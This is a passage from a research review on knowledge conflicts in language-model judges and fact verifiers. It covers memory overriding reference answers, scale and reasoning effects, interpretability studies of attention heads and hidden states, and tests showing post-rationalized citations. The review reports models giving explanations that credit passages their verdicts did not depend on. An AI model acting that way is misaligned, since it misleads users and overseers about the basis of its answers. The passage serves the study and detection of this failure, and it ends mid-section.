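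Lee and colleagues checked whether the swap itself confused the judges. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. On Natural Questions, the gap nearly disappeared. This check used different questions, but the result fits a conflict with memory much better than a general failure to follow the grading instructions.

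Plausible swaps had a smaller effect. On SciQ, they produced gaps of 13.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 22.0 for GPT-4o and 19.1 for Qwen-3-30B. A judge may treat an absurd reference as a dataset error, so the large gaps from random swaps probably overstate how often it would reject a believable one. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for fast-changing facts than for stable ones. Marjanović and colleagues instead found that models updated their answers less readily for changing facts, though the two studies classified facts differently.

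### What the judge results say about size

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges and that increasing model size does not reduce it. For models that answer without reasoning, their figures mostly support the claim about size. The SciQ gap narrowed by 7 points between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1. It widened by 15 points between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen-2.5, although the average gap over the four datasets hardly changed. The gap also widened between Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-30B, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen-3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

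Model generation had no consistent effect either. Llama-3.3-70B has the same number of parameters as the earlier Llama-3.1-70B, but its SciQ gap was 19 points wider. GPT-4.1's was 8 points narrower than GPT-4o's.

The conclusion does not extend to reasoning models. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a SciQ gap of 13.8 points, against 49.3 for the version that answers directly and 40.0 for the smaller thinking model. GPT-5's average gap was 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that all judges showed substantial drops.

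Reasoning changed the kind of error Qwen-3-4B made more than it changed the size of the gap. When the reference was swapped, the direct version rejected most candidates. The thinking version accepted more candidates of both kinds but did not follow the reference more faithfully. It accepted 92.7 percent of the candidates that matched the swapped reference, but it also accepted the original answer 76 percent of the time.

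### How judging resembles verification

A judge's task is close to claim verification. The question and candidate answer together make a claim, the reference answer is the evidence, and "correct" and "incorrect" correspond to "supported" and "refuted". If a judge rejects "Joyce John II" when the reference is also "Joyce John II", its memory has overridden evidence that supports the claim.

The comparison is imperfect, and the differences between the two tasks could raise or lower the rates. A judge only has to compare two short answers, whereas a verifier may have to interpret a passage, which leaves more room for error. But a bare reference offers no source or argument. Xie and colleagues found that fluent passages persuaded models far more often than swapped names did, so a verifier with a well-written document may rely less on memory. The grading rules also make a mismatched candidate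 incorrect, while altered evidence may leave a claim unresolved.

The standard grading prompt did not tell judges to ignore their own knowledge. When Lee and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-4o's SciQ gap fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. They say their results do not establish that the same failure occurs in fact verification.

In ablation tests on FEVER claims, Qwen-2.5-32B withdrew unsupported verdicts more completely than the 7B version, although it had the wider gap as a judge on SciQ. Models score better on the ablation tests if they are willing to abstain, which they cannot do as judges.

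### Size when the evidence is a document

In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 12 models from four families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They altered facts from Wikidata and had Llama-3-70B write passages supporting the false versions. The models then answered multiple-choice questions that they had already answered correctly both with and without evidence.

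When a model was given only a contrary passage, its memorization ratio was below 50 percent in every case. In a second test, each model was given one passage that supported its memorized answer and one that contradicted it, in random order. Larger models within each family gave their memorized answer less often there. In Llama-2, the ratio fell by about 5 points from 7B to 13B and by another 6 from 13B to 70B. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting knowledge.

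That result doesn't show that larger models follow their evidence more closely, because the input supported both answers. Passage order also explains part of the result. When the contrary passage came last, the ratio was 56.4 percent for Llama-2-7B and 39.0 percent for Llama-2-70B, a difference of about 17.5 points. If both orders were equally common in the main test, the difference in the other order was only about 5.5 points. Much of the size effect in Llama-2 may therefore come from the larger model's stronger preference for whichever passage came last.

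Some of the passages did not contradict the remembered fact. One type gave a future date, such as Elon Musk being the CEO of Google in 2035, and another described a different person with the same name. When Su and colleagues added the year or a description of the person to the question, Llama-3-70B's ratio fell from 67.5 to 8.3 percent. Without those details, many of its apparent memory answers were reasonable answers to an ambiguous question.

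Li and colleagues gave models a single contrary sentence and also found that the larger Llama-2 model did slightly better. The 70B model kept its answer from memory on 3.1 percent of Natural Questions items, compared with 7.2 percent for the 7B model. On PopQA, both rates were about 1 percent or less. Differences between generations were much larger, and the newer models kept their answers more often. Llama-3.2-3B, which is newer and smaller than both Llama-2 models, did so on about a quarter of the Natural Questions items, and GPT-4 did so more than twice as often as ChatGPT. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of the newer models overlooked context faithfulness in training.

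Other studies have found that resistance to context grows with model size. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), the context consisted of statements expressing a belief. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally followed these statements less often, and the 1B Gemma model followed almost all of them. Qwen3 models followed them at a high, fairly steady rate across sizes.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the pull of context more directly in models trained only to predict text. Such models have had no training in following instructions, so the second prediction about size applies to them much less. If ℓ is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word, the pull of the context on that word is

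Δ = ℓ(word | context) − ℓ(word | no context)

For example, if a model reads "The capital of Germany is Munich" before completing "The capital of Germany is", the pull is the resulting increase in its score for "Munich". For such false statements, the average pull fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. When an unrelated word such as "Calculator" replaced the statement, the pull toward that word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

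Kukreja and colleagues fitted both trends with a power law, E(N) = aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, so doubling a model's size reduces the pull of a false statement by about a fifth and increases the pull of a random word by about a sixth. This supports the first prediction, that larger models have more memory to resist with. However, the fit does not measure how often the models' final answers changed, and all the models are small by current standards.

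A model's memory can also alter evidence before a verifier judges it. *When Less is More* (2026) trained models to compress passages into a few vectors, from which another model reconstructed the text. Larger compressors more often replaced unusual facts with familiar ones, for example by changing a white strawberry to a red one. At fourfold compression, answers to questions about altered facts matched the source 83 percent of the time with a 3B Llama compressor and 71 percent with a 90B one. A verifier that compressed long evidence this way could lose the decisive fact before reaching a verdict.

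### When a better verifier follows its evidence less

The results on size seem contradictory partly because studies measure different things. Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on PAVE. Their Margin metric, which combines correction of wrong prior verdicts with persistence in right ones, rose with size and reached 0.50 for the 70B model. Persistence fell from the 3B to the 8B model but recovered at 70B, where correction also rose markedly.

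A higher Margin can accompany less context following. Suppose a small model and a large one each judge 100 claims, and each receives altered evidence where it was right and gold evidence where it was wrong:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 50 | 80 |
| Right verdicts kept | 20 (40%) | 60 (75%) |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 30 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Verdicts that follow the evidence | 60 | 35 |
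| Margin | 0.00 | 0.50 |

These invented numbers show why the measures can diverge. The large model follows its evidence on 35 claims, compared with 60 for the small model, mainly because it was right more often to begin with and so received more false evidence. It makes 5 harmful overrides and 60 useful ones, while the small model makes 20 of each. The small model would therefore do better on a test of context faithfulness but worse on PAVE.

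A model can also have high persistence because it sticks rigidly to its prior verdicts, whether right or wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute the persistence of the 1B and 3B Llama models, which had negative Margins, to this rigidity. Correction and persistence can therefore rise together, as they did from 8B to 70B, or move in opposite directions if a model only becomes more or less willing to change its verdict.

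The PAVE series is the most relevant evidence on size because it uses claims, but it covers only four models from one family. The series may also mix generations, because Meta released 1B and 3B versions only with Llama 3.2. The 0.50 cannot be compared with the summed Margins that Sun and colleagues report in their main test.

Models that handle conflict better can still be unreliable. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) covers disagreements within the supplied evidence. On conflicts that require inference, accuracy was 24.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 44.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model.

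### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can help a model notice what the evidence says, but it can also lead the model to recall facts that contradict it. Lee and colleagues found both effects when they told GPT-4o to explain its judgment before giving it. With plausible swaps, the gap shrank on all four datasets, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. With random swaps, it shrank on PopQA but grew on the other three, including from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ.

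Lee and colleagues read 50 of the random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right judgment into a wrong one. In every case, GPT-4o appealed to its own knowledge. One question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and candidate answers were both Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and marked the candidate incorrect. These cases show how reasoning can cause an override, but not how often it does, because Lee and colleagues selected only judgments that had gone from right to wrong.

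The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B improved under the same random swaps that made GPT-4o worse. One possible reason is that developers train reasoning models to use their intermediate steps well, while GPT-4o was only prompted to write such steps. But the thinking and direct versions of Qwen-3 were trained separately, so the 35-point difference between their SciQ gaps could reflect other parts of their training.

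Switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a better control. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also tested four other models. The models were given documents with false answers to 200 PopQA questions. When the prompt said to use only the document, the models followed it on 95 to 99 percent of questions, with or without thinking, and never gave the correct answer from memory. These rates are so high that reasoning could hardly raise them. The prompt also told every model to reason step by step, so even the versions with thinking switched off wrote out some reasoning.

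The timing of the reasoning also matters. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason from one version of a document and then answer from a second version that supported a different answer. In one example, the first version gave a false birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon and the second gave the true one. Models that answered without reasoning again repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0 percent of conflicts.

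Increasing model size helped only a little. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require two passages, Qwen3-4B followed the current evidence in 8.7 percent of answers and Qwen3-32B in 21.4 percent. Rearranging the input helped more. When Li, Shi and Li put the old reasoning into a new request and placed the current evidence after it, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 78.0 percent of conflicts, up from 24.0 percent. In two of the three models they tested both ways, most of the improvement came from the order of the inputs.

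Telling the model to verify the old reasoning did not solve the problem, but having it reason again from the current evidence did in most cases. Good evidence also helped more before the reasoning than after it. On MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-passage questions, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0 percent of questions correctly when irrelevant passages were present throughout, 39.5 percent when they were removed after it reasoned but before it answered, and 47.0 percent when they were removed before it reasoned.

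The outdated conclusion in these tests came from a document rather than from training, so repeating it is not a case of parametric knowledge overriding evidence. But a verifier that starts reasoning before its search is complete could write a remembered verdict into its reasoning and carry it forward in the same way. Li, Shi and Li did not test that case.

Results for models released in 2026 are also mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the current evidence in only 58.4 percent of these conflicts, even with the old reasoning in a separate request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a contrary document almost every time it appeared alone, but less often after they had given their own answer. These tests all involved question answering, not claim verification.

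## What happens inside the model during a conflict

The results so far come from changing a model's input and observing its output. Some researchers have examined the model's internal computation to find where remembered facts and supplied text compete. Most used small open models and one-sentence conflicts about facts such as capital cities, which are much simpler than most claims in fact verification.

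### Heads, layers and hidden states

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that state over a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. If x is a token's hidden state after layer ℓ, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the feed-forward layer, then

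x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a raw score for every possible next token. The model builds this state by adding together the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward layers, so researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers a particular token's score. *ReDeEP* (2024), which covers errors in answers based on retrieved documents, gives the usual account, in which some attention heads copy tokens from the context and feed-forward layers store facts.

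To study how memory and context compete, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. Switching off parts of the models suggested that early feed-forward layers add stored information to the words in the prompt, and that attention heads in later layers pass first the question and then possible answers to the final token. Memory heads extract the remembered "Paris" from the token "France", while context heads copy "Rome". When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the final token's access to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking its access to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely.

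When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it now copied that answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name. The confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues measured could work the same way, with memory affecting which passage a model copies from. A verifier could then quote real evidence for a verdict that came from its memory.

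*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also describes the process as a contest between recall and copying. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, the heads that favoured the true answer worked mainly by suppressing the copied word, so a "memory head" may do little recalling itself.

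The conflict between the answer a model remembers and the one the retrieved evidence supports seems to become visible late in the network. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the hidden state after each layer into word scores and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This method can miss information that a model holds in another form, so the choice may begin earlier.

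### Reversing one head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested whether changing a single attention head could change the model's answer. They estimated how strongly each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b promoted the remembered capital over the false one in the prompt. They then chose a head in layer 15 that consistently promoted the remembered capital and multiplied its value vector, the information it passes on, by −0.7.

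Over 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that gave the prompt's city rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and the share that gave the remembered capital fell from 43 to 4 percent. About a third of the rise corresponds to a fall in answers that gave neither city. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it, so the head suppresses the answer it previously promoted. The result shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally determines it. Strengthening the same head had much less effect, raising the share of remembered answers only to 50 percent.

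The head seems to be specific to geography. The words it promotes most are largely geographical, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, reducing both remembered and in-context answers and producing more invalid ones. The heads that Jin and colleagues called universal were chosen using capital cities and also controlled answers about official languages, countries and continents, which are all geographical subjects too. A head found this way might be of little use for checking claims about vaccines.

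### Heads that change role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can have opposite effects even within one subject. They removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time, using false statements about capitals. In one version the false answer appeared in a single sentence, and in the other a fluent passage argued for it. The table shows how removing each head changed the probability of the false answer:

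| Head removed | Single sentence | Fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

These four heads had the largest effects in the single-sentence test. The effects of two of them reversed when the passage was fluent, so removing them made the remembered answer more likely. Li, Chen and Tong explain that what a head does depends on its input, which earlier layers have changed. This also makes it hard to combine interventions. With fluent passages, removing the most effective head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

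They also show mathematically how one head can do both jobs. In a simplified two-layer model, C₁ is how strongly the head attends to a word it could copy, and C₃ is how strongly it adds that word to the output. C₂ and C₄ are the corresponding strengths for the subject and the fact remembered about it. The model gives the remembered fact when

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

and otherwise copies. In a real model these strengths vary with the input, so the same head could favour memory for one prompt and context for another.

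Larger and newer models may also spread the work over more heads. Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened two heads in GPT-2 small, which raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the head that most favoured the false answer or strengthening two that favoured the true one raised the share only from 15 to 22 percent. Even in GPT-2 small, the intervention worked best on prompts about cars and computers, where a product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Rewording the prompts as questions gave 50 percent true answers without changing any heads. These results are compatible with competition between recall and copying, but not with the idea of fixed memory heads that researchers could find once and then monitor.

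### Drift in a verifier's hidden states

Deng and colleagues looked for signs of memory use in claim verification. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with two prompts. The first contained a claim, evidence and an instruction to use only that evidence, while the second contained the claim alone and an instruction to use general knowledge. For each prompt, they selected the most active neurons (individual units in the network) that together made up 90 percent of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3 percent.

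They interpret the neurons specific to the claim-only prompt as a sign of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence. But the prompts differ in instructions and length as well as evidence, and any of these differences could activate different neurons. The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two ordinary evidence-based prompts would share.

Their second analysis follows the verifier's hidden state as they delete the sentences it cites. They recorded the state of the last input token in the final layer, just before the model began its output. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be this state with all the evidence, h⁽ʳ⁾ the state after r rounds of deletion, and h⁽ᴷ⁾ the state with the claim alone. The drift toward the claim-only state is

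Dir⁽ʳ⁾ = cos( h⁽ʳ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾ , h⁽ᴷ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾ )

A value of 1 means that deletion moved the state directly toward the claim-only state, and 0 means that deletion moved the state at a right angle to that direction.

The drift rose with each round on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. The version Deng and colleagues had trained to abstain showed a flatter trend. On FEVER and Check-COVID, the two versions' confidence intervals no longer overlapped by the second round. On Climate-FEVER, both versions were closer to the claim-only direction and their intervals overlapped. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because Climate-FEVER supplies isolated sentences instead of whole documents.

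The effect is modest where figures are reported. On SciFact, the measure rose from 0.427 to 0.456, a change in angle of about two degrees, while the trained version stayed near 0.430. Only the changes between rounds and the differences between models are informative. The starting value of 0.427 is not evidence of reliance on memory, because both differences in the formula start from h⁽⁰⁾, so even three unrelated states of equal length would typically give a cosine of about 0.5.

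Deng and colleagues conclude that the base model reverts to parametric knowledge as evidence is removed. The drift in its hidden states is consistent with this, but there is a simpler explanation. Each deletion makes the prompt more like the claim-only prompt, so the hidden states could become more similar even if the model never used its parametric knowledge. The hidden state just before the output also reflects the verdict the model is about to give, and the trained version nearly always abstained after a deletion, which could explain its flatter trend.

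A correlation like this can show that hidden states change systematically when evidence is removed, and it can suggest where to look for the cause. To show that memory produced the verdict, researchers would need to intervene, for example by moving the hidden state back along the claim-only direction and checking whether the verdict changes. Replacing the cited sentences with irrelevant ones of the same length would help rule out the effect of a shorter prompt.

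### Separating memory from context, token by token

Some words of a verifier's explanation may come from parametric knowledge and others from the retrieved evidence. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) measured both contributions at each token for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B on four question-answering datasets.

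Earlier work had placed memory and context at opposite ends of a single direction in the hidden state. Islam and colleagues prove that one direction cannot measure both. Suppose a token's hidden state contains a context contribution c and a memory contribution p. A single direction gives one number,

α = a·c + b·p

where a and b are fixed weights, and many pairs of c and p produce the same α. If a is 1 and b is −1, a token with c = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gets the same score, 0.1, as one with c = 0.2 and p = 0.1. The first draws heavily on both sources and the second on neither. This matters for verification because memory and evidence often agree. With two directions at right angles, one can measure c and the other p.

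To find these directions, Islam and colleagues ran each model on the same question and passage with three different instructions: ignore the passage, use only the passage, or consider it. They copied hidden states from one run into another to find the layers that carried the effect of the instruction, which in Llama were roughly layers 13 to 18 of 32. They then trained one direction so that copying its component from the "ignore" run produced the memory answer, and the other so that copying its component from the "only" run produced the context answer.

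The proof shows that one direction is too few, but not that two are enough. To support the claim that two are enough, Islam and colleagues note that two dimensions account for nearly all the variance in the hidden states of the answers. This is weak support, because the dimensions with the most variance need not be the ones that represent memory and context, a point they make themselves when rejecting another method. In a better test, they set the two components directly, without an instruction, and the models gave the same answer as under the matching instruction in 83 to 96 percent of cases.

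The answer token aligned more with the context direction when memory and the passage conflicted, and more with the memory direction when they agreed. Explanations typically drew more on context at first, then on both, with slightly more from memory. The balance fluctuated more in longer explanations. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the memory contribution to the answer on three of the four datasets.

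The model could still draw on memory when given evidence. In one check, the memory contribution was 0.82 with no passage, 0.65 with the first 50 tokens of a passage, and 0.85 with the full passage. The context contribution rose from 0.24 to 0.58 to 0.87 across the same conditions. It should have been close to zero with no passage, so the context direction must also pick up something other than context.

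Islam and colleagues studied hallucinations, meaning text that the source document does not support, using two datasets in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Responses with hallucinations drew more on memory than on context, while faithful ones were more balanced. On RAGTruth, the larger dataset, the average shares in Llama were 0.54 memory and 0.46 context for responses with hallucinations, and 0.51 memory and 0.49 context for faithful ones. These responses included answers, summaries and extracted information, but not explanations of fact-checking verdicts.

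The difference is only three points. The shares also lose some of the information that the second direction added, because dividing each contribution by the total again makes a token that draws heavily on both sources look the same as one that draws on neither.

Changing the components affected how often the model hallucinated. Without intervention, 243 of 450 responses contained hallucinations. The count fell to 202 with the memory component lowered, to 221 with the context component raised, and to 193 with both changes. Islam and colleagues report that all three reductions are statistically significant, with p = 0.048 for raising context alone. But Fisher's exact test, which they name as their method, gives a p-value of about 0.16 for those counts. The reduction from lowering memory alone remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.008. The memory direction therefore probably contributes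 to hallucination in this model, although Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the only or complete cause.

### Could these signals flag an override?

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can identify from hidden states whether an answer came from context or memory, even in kinds of conflict absent from its training data. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) adds causal evidence, since changing a model's cached internal states changed whether it answered from context or memory.

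However, a verifier can use memory without overriding the evidence, because the two can agree. Detecting an override therefore also requires determining which verdict the evidence supports, which is the verifier's own task. Running the verifier on the claim alone would narrow the search. A verdict that changes when the evidence is added cannot be an override, so a monitor would only need to examine verdicts that stay the same.

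Signals that separate groups of responses may also be too weak to judge individual ones. A three-point difference in average shares, like the one on RAGTruth, is little help in judging a single response unless the scores in each group vary very little. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) reports this limit for its own measure, which detects average differences in a model's internal states but cannot show whether a given output came from context or memory. A model that shows no difference may still be using its memory in a way the measure misses.

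False alarms would be a problem even for a fairly good detector. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 verdicts are overrides, and that a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest. It would flag 40 overrides and 95 others, so about 70 percent of its warnings would be false. Such a detector could still be useful for choosing which verdicts a person should check, but not for rejecting verdicts automatically.

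All these methods also require access to a model's internal states, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally do not provide. For open models, the methods still need to be tested on individual claims with known overrides. Deng and colleagues studied claims but reported only average drift, while Islam and colleagues learned and tested their two directions on question answering.

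## Explanations that credit evidence the verdict did not depend on

A claim verifier's explanation can cite a passage that supports the verdict but did not influence it. If the verifier derived the verdict from its parametric knowledge and then retrieved a passage that agreed, the explanation wrongly credits the passage. Users can open the passage to check that it supports the verdict, but few can inspect the verifier's hidden states to investigate whether the verdict depended on it.

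### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate these two properties. Suppose a model receives a set of documents A and writes a statement s with a citation to document a. The citation is correct if a supports s. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- a is one of the documents in A
- a supports s
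- a had a causal effect on s

Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, which is easy to turn into a claim: "Berlin is the capital of Germany." Passage 1 gives Berlin as the capital, and passage 2 only praises the city's nightlife. The verifier returns "supported" and cites one of them:

| Source of the verdict | Passage cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
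| Memory | 1 | Yes | No |
| Memory | 2 | No | No |

The output is identical in the first two rows, but the process behind it differs. Wallat and colleagues call the process in the last two rows post-rationalization.

Under their definition, a citation can fail even when it names the true cause of the verdict. If a verifier misread the nightlife sentence as proof and then cited it, the citation would fail because the sentence doesn't support the claim.

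The causal condition is hard to apply when the verifier's memory and the evidence agree, because removing the passage would not change the verdict even if the verifier had used it.

### Why checks on the text miss the difference

The usual automatic check runs a natural language inference model on a statement and its cited passage, so the first two rows of the table would get the same result. Human checks have the same limit. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (2024), annotators read an explanation with the citations to one passage hidden and mark the sentences that should cite it. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares models' explanations of misleading scientific claims with those of experts. Where the reasoning differs, it checks whether the model's is grounded in the cited study, relevant and sufficient. Both methods can find bad explanations, but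 a verdict the model reached from memory would still pass if a well-chosen passage were attached.

Readers catch some errors that are visible in the explanation itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), ChatGPT rejected a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, they most often relied on self-contradictions like this one (40.7 percent). If they also had the retrieved passages, they mostly relied on those (63.5 percent). *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not make people follow wrong advice more often than having no explanation did, though cherry-picked extracts could be highly persuasive, according to the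 paper.

Such safeguards work against wrong verdicts, but a reader who opens the passage about Berlin will find nothing wrong, whether the verdict came from the passage or from the verifier's memory. Although the citation lets the reader confirm the claim, it doesn't show whether the verifier would have changed its verdict if the passage had been different. That matters for the next claim, on which the verifier's memory may be wrong. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest for people who depend on AI for information but lack the expertise to judge the documents themselves.

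Wallat and colleagues point out that if a system writes its answer first and searches for sources afterwards, its citations are unfaithful by design. A system that writes the answer and citations together may be faithful, but isn't guaranteed to be.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by checking whether a few copied words could attract a citation. The test has four steps:

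1. A model answers a question from retrieved passages. Asked for the biggest penguin, it might write "Emperor Penguin" and cite passage 1.
2. The experimenters copy the cited words, without any context, to the end of a different passage.
3. They ask the same question again, with the altered passage among the documents.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered passage for those words.

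The passage the model originally cited stays in the input and still supports the answer, so a model that chooses citations by meaning is unlikely to cite the altered passage.

The model was Cohere's Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was trained to give cited answers. It answered questions from Natural Questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each question. It cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when it had earlier judged that passage relevant but not cited it, and in 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else. When the words were put in a random document, the rate was 12 percent.

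Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They ran the same input without the planted words and subtracted the result:

Effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan altered a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. This rate is not evidence of post-rationalization, because they had selected the passage for being cited, and the rate in the control, with nothing planted, was 100 percent. They avoided the problem by counting only citations attached to the sentence that matched the original statement.

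The control rate is zero by construction for retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and the model repeats its original answer because it always picked its most probable next token. For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2 percent.

The table compares the two studies on Natural Questions, using the stricter count for Qwen:

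| Passage that received the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited for another statement | 55% | 13.0% |
| Random | 12% | 10.8% |

The middle figure for Qwen comes from only 69 statements. For retrieved but uncited passages, Qwen's rate was 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, two other sets of questions about Wikipedia. Pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, or 12.9 percent, which is closer to one in eight than to Khan and Bhuyan's summary of roughly one citation in seven. No single figure describes the model, since its rate on RAGTruth, which uses web text, was 2.9 percent.

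### Why one study found 57 percent and the other 14

The new control cannot explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing from the 14 percent. The two studies' results for random passages are also nearly the same, so the cause must mainly affect retrieved passages.

Part of the gap may exist because the studies counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Wallat and colleagues altered 1,344 random documents, but their 12 percent is 116 out of 936. They seem to have counted only the answers in which the original words reappeared, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time. If the 57 percent was also calculated from only those answers, the rate over all cases could be as low as 36 to 40 percent. Even then, a gap of more than 20 points would remain.

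The citation format probably accounts for some of the rest. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation. Qwen had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so it could cite the altered passage only by replacing the original citation. This difference would matter less for random documents, because Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and may have screened most of them out.

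The models also differ in size and training, and the studies planted different words. Wallat and colleagues planted the phrases that Command R+ had itself marked as cited. Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most characters, which could be an awkward fragment. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Rewarding correct answers

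Developers increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker rewards final answers that match a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, citations moved to the altered passage in 12.8 percent of cases for Search-R1, 14.1 percent for ReSearch and 14.7 percent for R-Search, compared with 14.0 percent for the original model. R-Search exceeded the original model's rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (5.9 against 2.9 percent).

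It makes sense that the training didn't help, since an agent earns the full reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a fall from the original 14 percent to 10 percent on Natural Questions. The agents also received fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so the result may not hold in normal use.

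### What a moved citation proves

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, adding four words to the input changed which source Qwen cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the input.

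The citation clearly followed the words, but this doesn't show where the answer came from. Qwen may have drawn on its parametric knowledge for the answer and then selected a passage with matching words, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. It may instead have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then chosen the citation by a separate, shallow match. Khan and Bhuyan raise another possibility, that the model was following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words. They did not check flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

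Telling these apart would require at least the model's answer without any passages, which neither study reports. An unchanged citation doesn't rule out memory either, because a model could answer every question from memory, choose its citations by carefully comparing meaning, and never cite a passage because of a planted phrase. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often memory produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues' statement that models post-rationalized up to 57 percent of citations claims more than their test can show.

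Neither study used claims and verdicts. But searches for evidence often return pages that repeat a claim's wording without giving any reason to believe it, much like the altered passages. If verifiers also cite by matching words, they may cite a page that repeats a rumor instead of one that investigates it.

### Replacement citations after deletion

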